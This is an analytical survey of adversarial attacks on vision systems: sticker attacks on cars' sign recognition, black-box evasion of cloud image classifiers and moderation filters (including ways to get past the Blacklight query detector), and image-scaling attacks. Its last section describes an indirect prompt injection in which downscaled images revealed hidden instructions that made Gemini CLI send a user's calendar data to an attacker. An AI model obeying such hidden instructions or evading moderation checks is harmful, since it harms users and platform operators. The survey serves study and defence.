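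Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks on STOP signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. C1 could read only STOP signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both, so there were five functions to attack. They chose the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests: the sticker attack on detectors by Eykholt and colleagues, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and one that Jia and colleagues published in 2022. They computed each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of function, attack and substitute model.

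Each car drove towards the sign three times per combination, at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before reaching a STOP sign or while passing a speed limit sign. Without an attack, every car displayed its signs every time.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Computed on YOLO v5 | Computed on Faster R-CNN |
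|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | none of 5 functions | 1 of 5: STOP on C2 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 5: STOP on C2 | none of 5 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | none of 5 | none of 5 |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The original rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the lowest original rate defeated C2's STOP-sign function every time, while the attack by Jia and colleagues, which had also succeeded against an unnamed car in their own paper, failed in every test.

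None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. Their versions performed about as well as the published ones or better on the original models. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

Each 0% in the results is weak evidence because it rests on only three runs, and an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not change the picture because all three always agreed, but three runs are too few to support that. The 84 failures in 90 runs are much better evidence that these attacks do not work on cars in general. Wang and colleagues also claim too much when they say the results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, because that figure counts every car sold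 by the five possible brands and they tested only one model from each of four.

When the stickers hid a sign from the car, its symbol did not appear on the dashboard, but a driver looking at the road would still have seen a STOP sign with stickers on it. The test did not measure how a car would have driven. The result matters more for a car that acts on the signs it detects.

### Cars that remember a sign

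One reason for the gap may be a feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. They parked each car, displayed a sign for one or three seconds, then hid it for up to a minute before driving past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign every time until they had passed its position. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. C1 showed no spatial memorisation.

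If a car remembers the signs it detects, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough to store it. A fake sign has to work only once. Earlier studies reported the share of frames in which an attack worked, which does not capture this difference. For example, an attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half fools the model in 50% of frames, but it would always fail to hide a sign and always succeed in faking one.

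Wang and colleagues therefore propose two measures of success for the whole system. The distance over which the car can normally detect the sign is $d$, its speed is $v$, and $t$ is the shortest time it needs to store a detection. The approach then contains $k = d/(vt)$ separate chances to detect the sign. The researchers divide the distance into $n$ equal segments and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each one, written $f_i$ for hiding and $g_i$ for a fake sign:

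$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,k/n} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-g_i)^{k/n}$$

SysHA is the probability that hiding works at every chance, and SysAA the probability that a fake sign works at least once.

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), can see a sign from 30 metres away, and needs a tenth of a second to store it. The car covers 1.5 metres in that time, so it has 20 chances to store the sign. An attack that hides the sign must work at every chance, so if it works 90% of the time at each one, it succeeds with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so if the car detects it 10% of the time at each chance, it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

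These numbers depend heavily on how fast the car stores a sign. The cars took at most a second, but Wang and colleagues did not test shorter times.

| Time to store a sign | Chances | Hiding at 90% per chance | Fake sign at 10% per chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.5 s | 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 1 s | 2 | 81% | 19% |

For their own estimates, the researchers averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. They reprinted the attacks, filmed them outdoors and ran public models on the video. With full knowledge of the model, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid the STOP sign in 56.8% of frames. It succeeded in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of those from 5 to 10 metres. The low rate at close range helps explain why its SysHA was just 6.6%. The hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* had a SysHA of 45.1%.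 Against models they were not computed on, the three attacks succeeded in an average of 39.1% of frames and had an average SysHA of 12.6%.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the chances are independent, and they probably are not. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so an attack that works in one will usually work in the next. If all 20 chances always had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the fake sign 10%. The rates for a real car presumably lie between these and the ones obtained by multiplying. The runs against C2 also suggest that the chances are strongly linked, unless the attack was almost perfect throughout. Each approach lasted about 20 seconds, and if the attack had worked 90% of the time in each second independently, the probability of three complete successes in a row would have been less than 1 in 500.

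Memory also does not fully explain the car results. C1 had none, which should have made it the easiest to attack, yet its STOP-sign function resisted all six hiding attacks. The only car that failed, C2, had memory. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, and their tests on cars do not support a stronger claim. They do not know why C2's STOP-sign function was so vulnerable. Their possible explanations include that its maker tuned it to avoid false alarms or that its model is old.

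By the researchers' formula, a car at 5 mph has six times as many chances to detect a sign as one at 30 mph. If memory does protect cars, it protected them more in the slow rooftop tests than it would on the road, so the 6.67% may understate the risk at normal speeds.

### What memory, maps and other sensors can defend

Memory is already used as a defence against hiding and takes few resources. It also makes any further defence easier, because a filter or a better model has to recover the sign only once during the approach. But memory makes it harder to defend against fake signs, because the defence has to work every time the sign could be detected. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, when the attacker knows the model, the fake sign has about a third of the hiding attack's success rate measured by share of frames. On the system measures, the fake sign is stronger, at 87.6% against 45.1%. When the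 attacks had to transfer to other models, the figures were 64.2% for the fake sign and 12.4% for hiding.

Nobody has confirmed these figures on the four cars, because Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on them. They mention an earlier study that claimed fake signs affected one Tesla model, but it tried each attack only once. An attacker could also put up an ordinary copy of a STOP sign, which needs no machine learning, so a computed pattern is useful only if the attacker doesn't want people nearby to recognise it as a sign.

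Attacks that change one speed limit into another, like those of Morgulis and colleagues, fall between the two cases. They have to work at a distance if the car keeps the first reading it stores, and close up if later readings replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues did not test which the cars do.

A manufacturer could make the car wait for several detections before it stores a sign, but this makes hiding attacks easier while making fake signs less effective. In the example with 20 chances, suppose the car requires five detections. The fake sign that it detects 10% of the time now succeeds in about 4% of approaches, down from 88%. The hiding attack that works 90% of the time still leaves the real sign detected 10% of the time, so it now succeeds in about 96% of approaches. In both cases the car detects a sign in about one picture out of ten, so it needs another source of information to tell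 the real sign from the fake one, whatever the threshold.

Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can help a car locate a vehicle or a pedestrian, but Pavlitska and colleagues point out that sign recognition relies on the camera image alone, so other sensors cannot correct recognition mistakes. A map is more promising. With one, the car could identify a permanent STOP sign that the camera missed, and check for false detections where the map shows no sign. Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of the 13 brands they knew offered sign recognition. For 12 of them, including all those they tested, they found no mention of any source other than the camera. The rooftop signs in their tests were also not on any map, so a map cannot explain why the attacks failed.

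Even a car with a good map has to obey signs that the map doesn't show, such as a temporary speed limit at roadworks. Ignoring these signs would make the car unsafe even without an attacker, but accepting them lets an attacker pass off a fake sign as a temporary one.

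## Image classifiers sold as web services: substitute models and repeated queries

Anyone with an account can upload a picture to an image classifier sold as a web service, so an attacker can send the file $x + r$ just as she computed it. The service may resize the image, but the perturbation $r$ does not have to survive printing, weather or a change of camera angle. However, the attacker does not have the model's gradient, because the operator keeps the parameters private and returns only labels, sometimes with confidence scores.

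Prediction services let anyone query a model directly, and researchers had attacked three of them by 2016. Sun and colleagues' 2018 survey claimed that such direct access was missing, which is fair for cameras but not for these services.

### Training a substitute on the service's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded a public collection of handwritten digits to each service, which trained a model on it automatically. To attack the model, they used only the label it returned for each picture.

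1. The attacker collects a few examples of what the model recognises. In one experiment, these were 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad.
2. She chooses an architecture for the substitute. A standard one for images is good enough.
3. She sends her examples to the service and records the labels.
4. She trains the substitute on the labelled examples.
5. She makes one new picture from each old one, which doubles the set, and goes back to step 3.
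6. After a few rounds, she computes perturbations on the substitute with the fast gradient sign method and sends the altered pictures to the service.

Step 5 is necessary because a few hundred examples are too few, and substitutes trained on random noise did not learn. The new picture is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla F_{O(x)}(x)\big)$$

where $O(x)$ is the label from the service, $F_{O(x)}$ the substitute's score for that label, and $\lambda$ the step size, here 0.1. The idea is to ask for labels where the output changes quickly, so that the substitute learns the target's decision boundary, which is where one label gives way to another. Taken literally, the plus sign moves a picture towards a higher score for the label it already has, and so away from the boundary. The researchers got better copies when they reversed the sign every few rounds. In a test on a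 neural network of their own, the substitute's agreement with the target rose from 78% to 89%.

The substitute doesn't have to be accurate. The researchers expanded the set of trackpad digits to 6,400 pictures, and the substitute trained on them classified only 67% of test digits correctly. The MetaMind model still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples computed on the substitute. When the researchers started with 150 digits from the public collection, the rate was 84.24%.

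Against Amazon and Google, they tried two kinds of substitute: a neural network and logistic regression, a much simpler model that adds up weighted pixel values. The figures are the share of 10,000 adversarial examples that the hosted model misclassified:

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
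| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

For the middle row, the researchers reversed the sign periodically and expanded only a random selection of pictures in the later rounds.

These rates are high partly because the task was easy. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the models misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. The perturbation changed pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the 8/255 in Eykholt and colleagues' tests. A person can still read a digit through that much noise, but the noise would be obvious on a photograph. Amazon's documentation also showed that its model was itself a logistic regression, although *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples also transfer between different types of model. The study showed that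 an outsider can attack a hosted model with a few hundred queries. It provides less evidence about models that a company has trained on its own large collection of photographs.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Google Cloud Vision is a model of that second kind, with several thousand possible labels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, wanted to make it give a label of their choice. Substitutes are unreliable for this. They cite an earlier attack on Clarifai, another commercial service, in which only 18% of targeted examples transferred. They therefore estimated the target's own gradient from its answers:

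$$\nabla P(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[P(y \mid x + \sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the attacker's label $y$. Each $u_i$ is a list of random numbers, one for every pixel value, $\sigma$ is a small constant, and $n$ is the number of lists. For each list, the attacker sends two pictures, one with $\sigma u_i$ added and one with $\sigma u_i$ subtracted. The larger the difference between the two probabilities returned, the more that list counts in the estimate.

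Suppose a picture has only two pixels and the true gradient, which the attacker can't see, is (2, −1). The model gives her label a probability of 0.300 on the current picture. She takes $\sigma = 0.01$ and two random lists:

| $u_i$ | Answer with $+\sigma u_i$ | Answer with $-\sigma u_i$ | Difference × $u_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.2) | 0.298 | 0.302 | (−0.002, −0.0048) |
| (−1.0, 0.4) | 0.276 | 0.324 | (0.048, −0.0192) |

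The last column adds up to (0.046, −0.024). Dividing by $2n\sigma = 0.04$ gives an estimate of (1.15, −0.6). The sizes are wrong, but the attack uses only the signs, which are right. It raises the first pixel by a fixed step, lowers the second, and starts again from the new picture.

Measuring each pixel separately would also have taken four queries in this example. But a colour picture for Inception v3 has 299 × 299 × 3 values, and measuring each one would take 536,406 queries for a single step. Ilyas and colleagues instead used batches of 50 random probes and accepted a rougher estimate.

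Google Cloud Vision also returned scores only for the labels it ranked highest. A photograph of skiers gets no score for "dog", so the attacker has nothing to measure at first. The researchers therefore started from a photograph of a dog. Their program moves every pixel as far towards the skiing photograph as it can while "dog" stays on the list, then uses the estimated gradient to raise the score for "dog". It repeats both steps until the picture looks like the skiing photograph. If the service returns labels without scores, the program adds random noise to the picture many times and uses how well the label keeps its place on the list as a substitute for the score.

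They measured all three situations on their own copy of Inception v3, with a randomly chosen target label and no pixel changed by more than 0.05. The costs in the last column use the price they quote for Clarifai, which gave 2,500 free queries and then charged at least $2.40 per thousand.

| What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
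| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

Ilyas and colleagues showed one example against the real service. Google Cloud Vision labelled the altered skiing picture "dog" with a score of 91%, though it still listed "snow" and "ice". The limit on the change to each pixel was 0.1, twice the limit in the other tests. Ilyas and colleagues did not report the number of queries, but *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) gives a figure of about 20,000. One picture shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) had already reported an attack on Google Cloud Vision in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, so this work also predates the survey.

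### Attacks that need only the label

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published at about the same time, uses only the model's predicted labels, not its scores. It starts from an image the model already gets wrong, makes small random changes, and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label. It originally needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably, but later attacks needed fewer.

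HopSkipJump replaces most of this wandering with a calculation. Each round has three parts:

1. The program takes the line between the current picture and the original and finds the decision boundary on it by binary search, which halves the remaining interval with every query.
2. It sends many slight random variations of the picture at the boundary. Each one counts as +1 if the model gets it wrong and −1 if not. Averaging the variations with these signs gives a direction that leads away from the correct label. This is the estimate of Ilyas and colleagues with the difference in scores reduced to a plus or a minus.
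3. It takes a large step in that direction and halves the step until the model gets the result wrong.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) tests several such attacks against a standard photograph classifier. It counts the queries each attack needed to reduce the median perturbation to a fixed size, and how many of those queries returned the label the attacker was trying to avoid.

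| Attack | Perturbation reached | Median queries | Came back with the label to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | $L_2$ = 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| HopSkipJump | $L_2$ = 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | $L_\infty$ = 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | $L_\infty$ = 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

RayS changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, and searches for the best pattern of signs by flipping the signs in whole rectangles of pixels. All of these attacks only had to produce some wrong label, which is much easier than producing a chosen one, so their query counts are not directly comparable with the 2.7 million in the earlier study.

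### Hiding scores, limiting queries and hardening the model

An operator can stop the simplest attacks by withholding the classifier's scores. The attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), for example, takes fewer than 20 lines of code but needs a continuous score to guide it. Withholding scores does not stop an attacker from training a substitute model on the service's labels alone. Papernot and colleagues did this with Amazon's service, discarding the probabilities it returned.

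Limits on the number of queries make every attack in this family harder, but 800 queries is not many, and Papernot and colleagues point out that several users can split the queries among themselves. Such limits are more useful against an attacker who needs tens of thousands of queries for each picture.

The operator can also harden the model through adversarial training, which Papernot and colleagues tried on a digit classifier of their own. When they trained it on perturbations of size 0.15 and attacked it with perturbations of 0.3, the fast gradient sign method succeeded only 10.12% of the time using the model's own gradient, but 38.54% of the time using a substitute's. The training had made the model's gradient less informative without removing the errors, and the substitute still had a usable gradient. Training on perturbations of 0.3 worked much better. It cut the substitute attack's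 success rate to 1.31%, though the rate rose to 10.30% when the attack used perturbations of 0.4. This kind of training seems to protect a model only up to roughly the size of perturbation used in training, so the operator has to guess how large a change an attacker will accept.

### What a flagged picture costs

Counting queries treats them all as equal, and on a moderated platform they are not. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past a social network's filter can upload holiday photographs all day, but each picture the filter flags counts against her account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

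$$Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of one that the filter flags. In their tests, at least half the queries of every existing attack would have been flagged.

An attacker can reduce that number by searching differently. Suppose she wants to find the decision boundary on a line between a harmless picture and a forbidden one, to the nearest thousandth. A binary search is quick, but about half its queries land on the forbidden side. If she instead starts from the harmless end and moves one step at a time, she can stop at the first flagged picture. She can also take coarse steps first and fine steps afterwards, which costs her two flagged pictures. With $c_0 = 1$, the costs are roughly:

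| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cost if $c_{\text{flagged}}$ = 10 | Cost if $c_{\text{flagged}}$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10 | 5 | 60 | 5,010 |
| One step at a time | up to 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 2,000 |
| Coarse, then fine | up to 63 | 2 | 83 | 2,063 |

The researchers estimate the real ratio at between 1,000 and 10,000. They base this on Facebook's published rules, which imposed a one-day restriction after seven violations but let users put 1,000 photographs in one album.

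The researchers tested a version of RayS that searches this way on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reach a median perturbation of 32/255, it needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. The original RayS needed only 225, but 172 were flagged. If each account allowed seven violations, the new version would need 12 accounts instead of 25. These account numbers are calculated, because the detector was a paid service that did not punish users for flagged pictures. A perturbation of 32/255 is also noticeable. The commercial detector was harder to fool than the researchers' own models, probably because real services accept only whole-number pixel values. Attacks designed for laboratory models often rely on changes smaller than 1/255, which an ordinary image file can't store.

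For attacks that minimise $L_2$, the same saving requires a much larger increase in total queries, with the stealthy versions making 350 to 1,420 times as many. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that these attacks can generate millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that Debenedetti and colleagues overlooked the cost of the unflagged queries. The second part is unfair, since Debenedetti and colleagues include a cost for every query in their formula and doubt that the $L_2$ attacks are practical. Eykholt and colleagues raise the more serious objection that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. Whether 79 are enough depends on how closely the operator links accounts.

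### Detecting near-duplicate queries

A stateful defence is a detector that compares new queries with earlier ones. An early version compared each picture with others from the same account and banned the account when the pictures were too similar. An attacker can get around this by opening more accounts.

Blacklight, published in 2022, compares each submitted picture with earlier ones from all accounts. The software rounds the pixel values coarsely, turns many short runs of pixels into codes, and keeps 50 of them as the picture's fingerprint (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023). A small perturbation leaves most runs unchanged after rounding, so near-duplicates share most of their codes. If a new picture shares about half its codes with a stored one, the service refuses to classify it. Every standard attack that Feng and colleagues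 tried against Blacklight had a success rate of 0%.

But a refusal also tells the attacker something. Feng and colleagues' method, OARS, uses refusals to find out how different two pictures have to be:

1. The attacker sends a batch of random variations of her picture and notes what share the service refuses.
2. If it refuses too many, she makes the variations larger, and otherwise smaller. A binary search finds the smallest size that mostly gets through.
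3. She runs the ordinary attack with variations of that size, and replaces any that the service still refuses.
4. She adjusts the attack's steps and its search for the boundary in the same way.

The success rates on large photographs protected by Blacklight changed as follows. Each figure is based on 100 pictures, and the query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Goal | Without OARS | With OARS | Average queries |
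|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate from scores | chosen label | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| HopSkipJump | chosen label | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| SurFree (labels only) | any wrong label | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack | any wrong label | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

The abstract's "almost 100%" therefore describes the best attack in each test. An attacker who sees only labels and needs the classifier to return a particular label still fails half the time. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries, at $1 to $1.50 per thousand, add only between less than a dollar and about $18 to the cost.

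Making Blacklight stricter did not help much. In a test on small photographs, raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the share of ordinary pictures it refused from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every OARS attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Banning accounts did not stop the attacks on the older defence either, because the standard attacks needed between 2 and 21 accounts. The researchers ran all of these models themselves. Debenedetti and colleagues, writing in the same year, still discussed stateful detection as something operators might adopt.

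*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the classifier's output labels and randomizes its queries enough that Blacklight detected none of its attempts. Blacklight detected 95–100% of the attempts by competing methods in the same comparison, so it still stops attackers who use an ordinary tool unchanged. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that a similarity check may mistake an honest customer's queries for an attack, since a security camera also sends long series of nearly identical pictures. One alternative it reviews is to flag accounts that send many pictures close to the decision boundary.

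Transfer attacks avoid these checks. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these attacks as the more practical threat because they depend less on feedback from the target.

### When the service is a chain of models

A commercial service may pass each picture through several models in turn, and the attacker may be able to copy only one of them. Collado and Stangl (2024), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, studied this in *Keep on Swimming* with a simulated cheque reader built from two public models. The first model finds the written amount and crops the picture to it, and the second reads the digits. They assumed that the attacker can query the first model but not build a substitute for it.

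An attacker who perturbs the cropped digits and pastes them back into the cheque often fails, because the perturbation also shifts the first model's crop. The second model receives a slightly different picture and reads the true amount. To avoid this, the paper's method pastes the altered digits into the full cheque every few steps and runs the first model again. If the crop has moved, the method continues from the new crop.

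The attack was meant to make the system read each of 20 cheques as a different amount. It worked on 80% of them, compared with 5% for an attack on the digits that did not check the crop. Averaging over random crops, a form of expectation over transformation, worked on 25% and took more than four times as long. Running HopSkipJump on the whole chain as if it were a single model produced the wrong amount, but the changes were too visible to be useful.

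Twenty cheques are a small sample, and the attacker had two advantages she might not have against a real service. She used the actual encoder of the second model, not a substitute she had trained. She could also see the first model's crop after each attempt, while a bank's software might return only the final amount.

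## Image resizing: pictures that change before the model sees them

Resizing can be a nuisance to an attacker who uploads files to a web service, but she can also exploit it. Many image models accept only one size of picture, such as 224 × 224 pixels, so the service shrinks larger uploads. The attacker can prepare a picture that shows a sheep at full size and a wolf once shrunk. The model labels it a wolf, which is correct for the picture it received. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that the attack would work even on a model that resisted every small perturbation.

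### Which pixels count

Suppose a service shrinks a row of twelve pixels to three, a scaling ratio of 4. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, copies one pixel from each group of four and ignores the rest. If it starts with the first pixel, it copies pixels 1, 5 and 9.

Every pixel in the row has a brightness of 0.8, and the attacker wants the small row to be dark, light, dark. She sets pixels 1 and 9 to 0.2 and leaves the other ten alone. Three resizing methods give different results for the altered row:

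| Method | Pixels it uses | Small row |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1, 5, 9 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 |
| Bilinear | 1–2, 5–6, 9–10 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 |
| Area averaging | all twelve | 0.65, 0.8, 0.65 |

Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of at most two neighbouring pixels in a row, and the nearer one counts for more. The table shows the case where it samples midway between two pixels, so both count equally. The attacker gets her 0.2 by also darkening pixels 2 and 10, and half the row still has no effect on the result. Bicubic resizing uses four neighbours, which covers this whole row but would leave gaps at a larger ratio.

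Area averaging weights all four pixels in a group equally. To lower a group's average to 0.2, the attacker must remove three quarters of its total brightness, for example by turning three of the four pixels black. Anyone looking at the full-size picture would see the change.

A picture has two dimensions, so the share of pixels that matter shrinks with the square of the ratio. Quiring and colleagues give an upper limit of $(\sigma/\beta)^2$, where $\beta$ is the scaling ratio and $\sigma$ the kernel width, the number of neighbouring pixels the method uses in each direction. With the widths they found in OpenCV and TensorFlow, two common software libraries, the limits are:

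| Method | Kernel width | Ratio 4 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 4% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 16% |
| Area averaging | same as the ratio | 100% | 100% |

The attacker can raise the ratio herself by uploading a larger picture. Her task is then

$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\text{scale}(x+r) - t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

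where $t$ is the small picture she wants and $\epsilon$ the error she will tolerate in any pixel. The model $f$ does not appear in the formula. She needs to know only the resizing method and the final size. Each small pixel is a fixed weighted sum of large ones, so a standard solver can find the smallest change that works.

### Four cloud services

Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). They first tried it on the neural network frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, using a picture of a sheep that became a picture of a wolf when shrunk. The attack worked against each framework's default resizing method. They did not verify that it worked against area averaging.

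They then attacked image recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, none of which disclosed its resizing method or the size its model needed. This secrecy gave little protection because there were few possibilities to try. The researchers considered 100 sizes and six methods, and each test picture could check four of the 600 combinations, so 150 pictures covered them all.

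For the main test, Xiao and colleagues collected 935 photographs with no sheep in them and altered each one so that it would shrink to the same picture of a sheep. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their most confident label for all 935. Azure, which returns descriptions and tags, gave more than 60% of the pictures a sheep tag with a confidence above 0.9.

These rates measure only how the services answered. The photographs were 800 × 600 pixels and the services shrank them to between 224 and 256 pixels a side, a scaling ratio between about 2.3 and 3.6. When Quiring and colleagues later showed such pictures to 36 people, the participants missed most of the hidden images only at ratios above 5. Some of the 935 may therefore have looked odd to a person. That would matter if the attacker had to get the picture past a human moderator, but not if only software checked it.

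All four companies responded to the report. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began to fix it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

Cropping or blurring the picture before shrinking it can disrupt the attack, because the pixels the attacker set may no longer be the ones that determine the smaller image. She can avoid this only if she knows about the step and can allow for it. Xiao and colleagues therefore suggested that operators could remove random rows and columns. They also proposed comparing the range of brightness before and after resizing. In their example, the similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary picture and 0.50 for an attack.

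*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes how an attacker could also use this flaw to hide manipulated pictures in training data. Xiao and colleagues considered this a realistic danger but had no evidence that anyone had done it.

### Repairing the resizing step

Quiring and colleagues found that OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow, another imaging library, already offered a safe method, area averaging. Pillow also widens its bilinear and bicubic kernels as the scaling ratio grows, so that no pixel is ignored. The standard attack could still make Pillow produce the wrong small image, but the participants always noticed the hidden picture in the large one.

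The researchers then designed attacks specifically against these methods. When they limited how many pixels the attack could change freely, to make it less visible, it almost never worked against Pillow. The success rate was 0% for bilinear resizing and 0.83% for bicubic. Against area averaging, they could always produce the small picture they wanted, but only by largely overwriting the big one. One version typically changed about half of all pixels, and never fewer than 28%. Choosing a harmless picture that already resembled the hidden one did not help enough.

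Area averaging still includes the attacker's pixels, which leave faint traces, so the model may not recognise the original subject even though it no longer detects the attacker's. For operators who need the right label, the researchers built a filter that runs before resizing. It replaces each pixel that the resizing method will use with the median of the surrounding pixels, excluding any that the method will also use. In the row of twelve, the remaining neighbours of pixels 1 and 9 are all 0.8, so the filter restores both to 0.8.

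The filter stopped every standard attack in tests on VGG19, a widely used image classifier. A cheaper version picks a random neighbour instead of computing the median:

| Filter | Attack pictures that got their original label back | Ordinary pictures that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 99.6–100% | 98.9–99.6% |
| Random neighbour | 88.1–97.7% | 89.1–98.0% |

The ranges cover different libraries and resizing methods. The median filter therefore loses about one correct label in a hundred on ordinary pictures. It also takes much longer than nearest-neighbour sampling, and the time grows with the square of the ratio. Even so, it was almost ten times faster than running VGG19. An operator who already runs a large neural network would hardly notice the added time, though it might matter on a small device that processes live video.

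Quiring and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. The median filter began to fail only when the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels around each target, and changing 20% already left obvious marks. Their claim to prevent every possible variant goes a little beyond this evidence, because they proved that their attack on the median filter makes the fewest possible changes only when the windows around neighbouring pixels don't overlap, and the actual filter's windows do overlap.

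Even so, this result is much firmer than those from defences inside a model. Resizing is a short, fixed formula, so the researchers could work out exactly which pixels matter and remove the attacker's control over them. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network. The operator doesn't have to retrain the model or make it more robust, and the repair doesn't depend on keeping anything secret.

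The repair stops an attacker from choosing the small picture outright, an ability that had made the attack independent of the model. It leaves the model's own errors in place, so an attacker can still compute an ordinary perturbation. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) attacks the resizing step and the model together, with techniques meant to get around the 2020 defences.

### Hidden text in AI assistants

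The problem returned when companies built assistants that can read text in pictures and act on it. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that looked harmless at full size but showed written instructions when shrunk. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that a language model reads for someone else.

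Trail of Bits, a security company, demonstrated the effect on these products:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers
- Gemini's web interface and its programming interface
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an assistant from another company

In the most serious case, a user gave Gemini CLI a picture, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI showed no preview, so the user could not see the text. Vertex AI Studio showed the original picture, not the smaller version that the model received. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible on each product but not how reliable it was.

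The theft also depended on how the researchers had connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links applications. The configuration approved every action without asking the user. According to AllMind's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of press coverage, Google did not consider this a vulnerability in its default configuration, because a user has to override the safe settings first. Trail of Bits describes the configuration as the default for the Zapier connection. Both accounts can be true, since the defaults belong to different software, but a user who follows the connector's standard setup may not realise that she has switched off a safeguard. Google's reported answer addresses only the theft, not the fact that the user and the model saw different pictures. Trail of Bits' post includes no response from Genspark.

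Trail of Bits recommends that developers stop shrinking pictures and limit the size of uploads instead. If a product has to transform a picture, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive, including in command-line tools. This helps only if somebody looks at the preview, which is unlikely when an assistant works through hundreds of files on its own. The company considers the strongest defense to be requiring the user's explicit consent before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. This would also limit the damage from instructions that reach the model in other ways.

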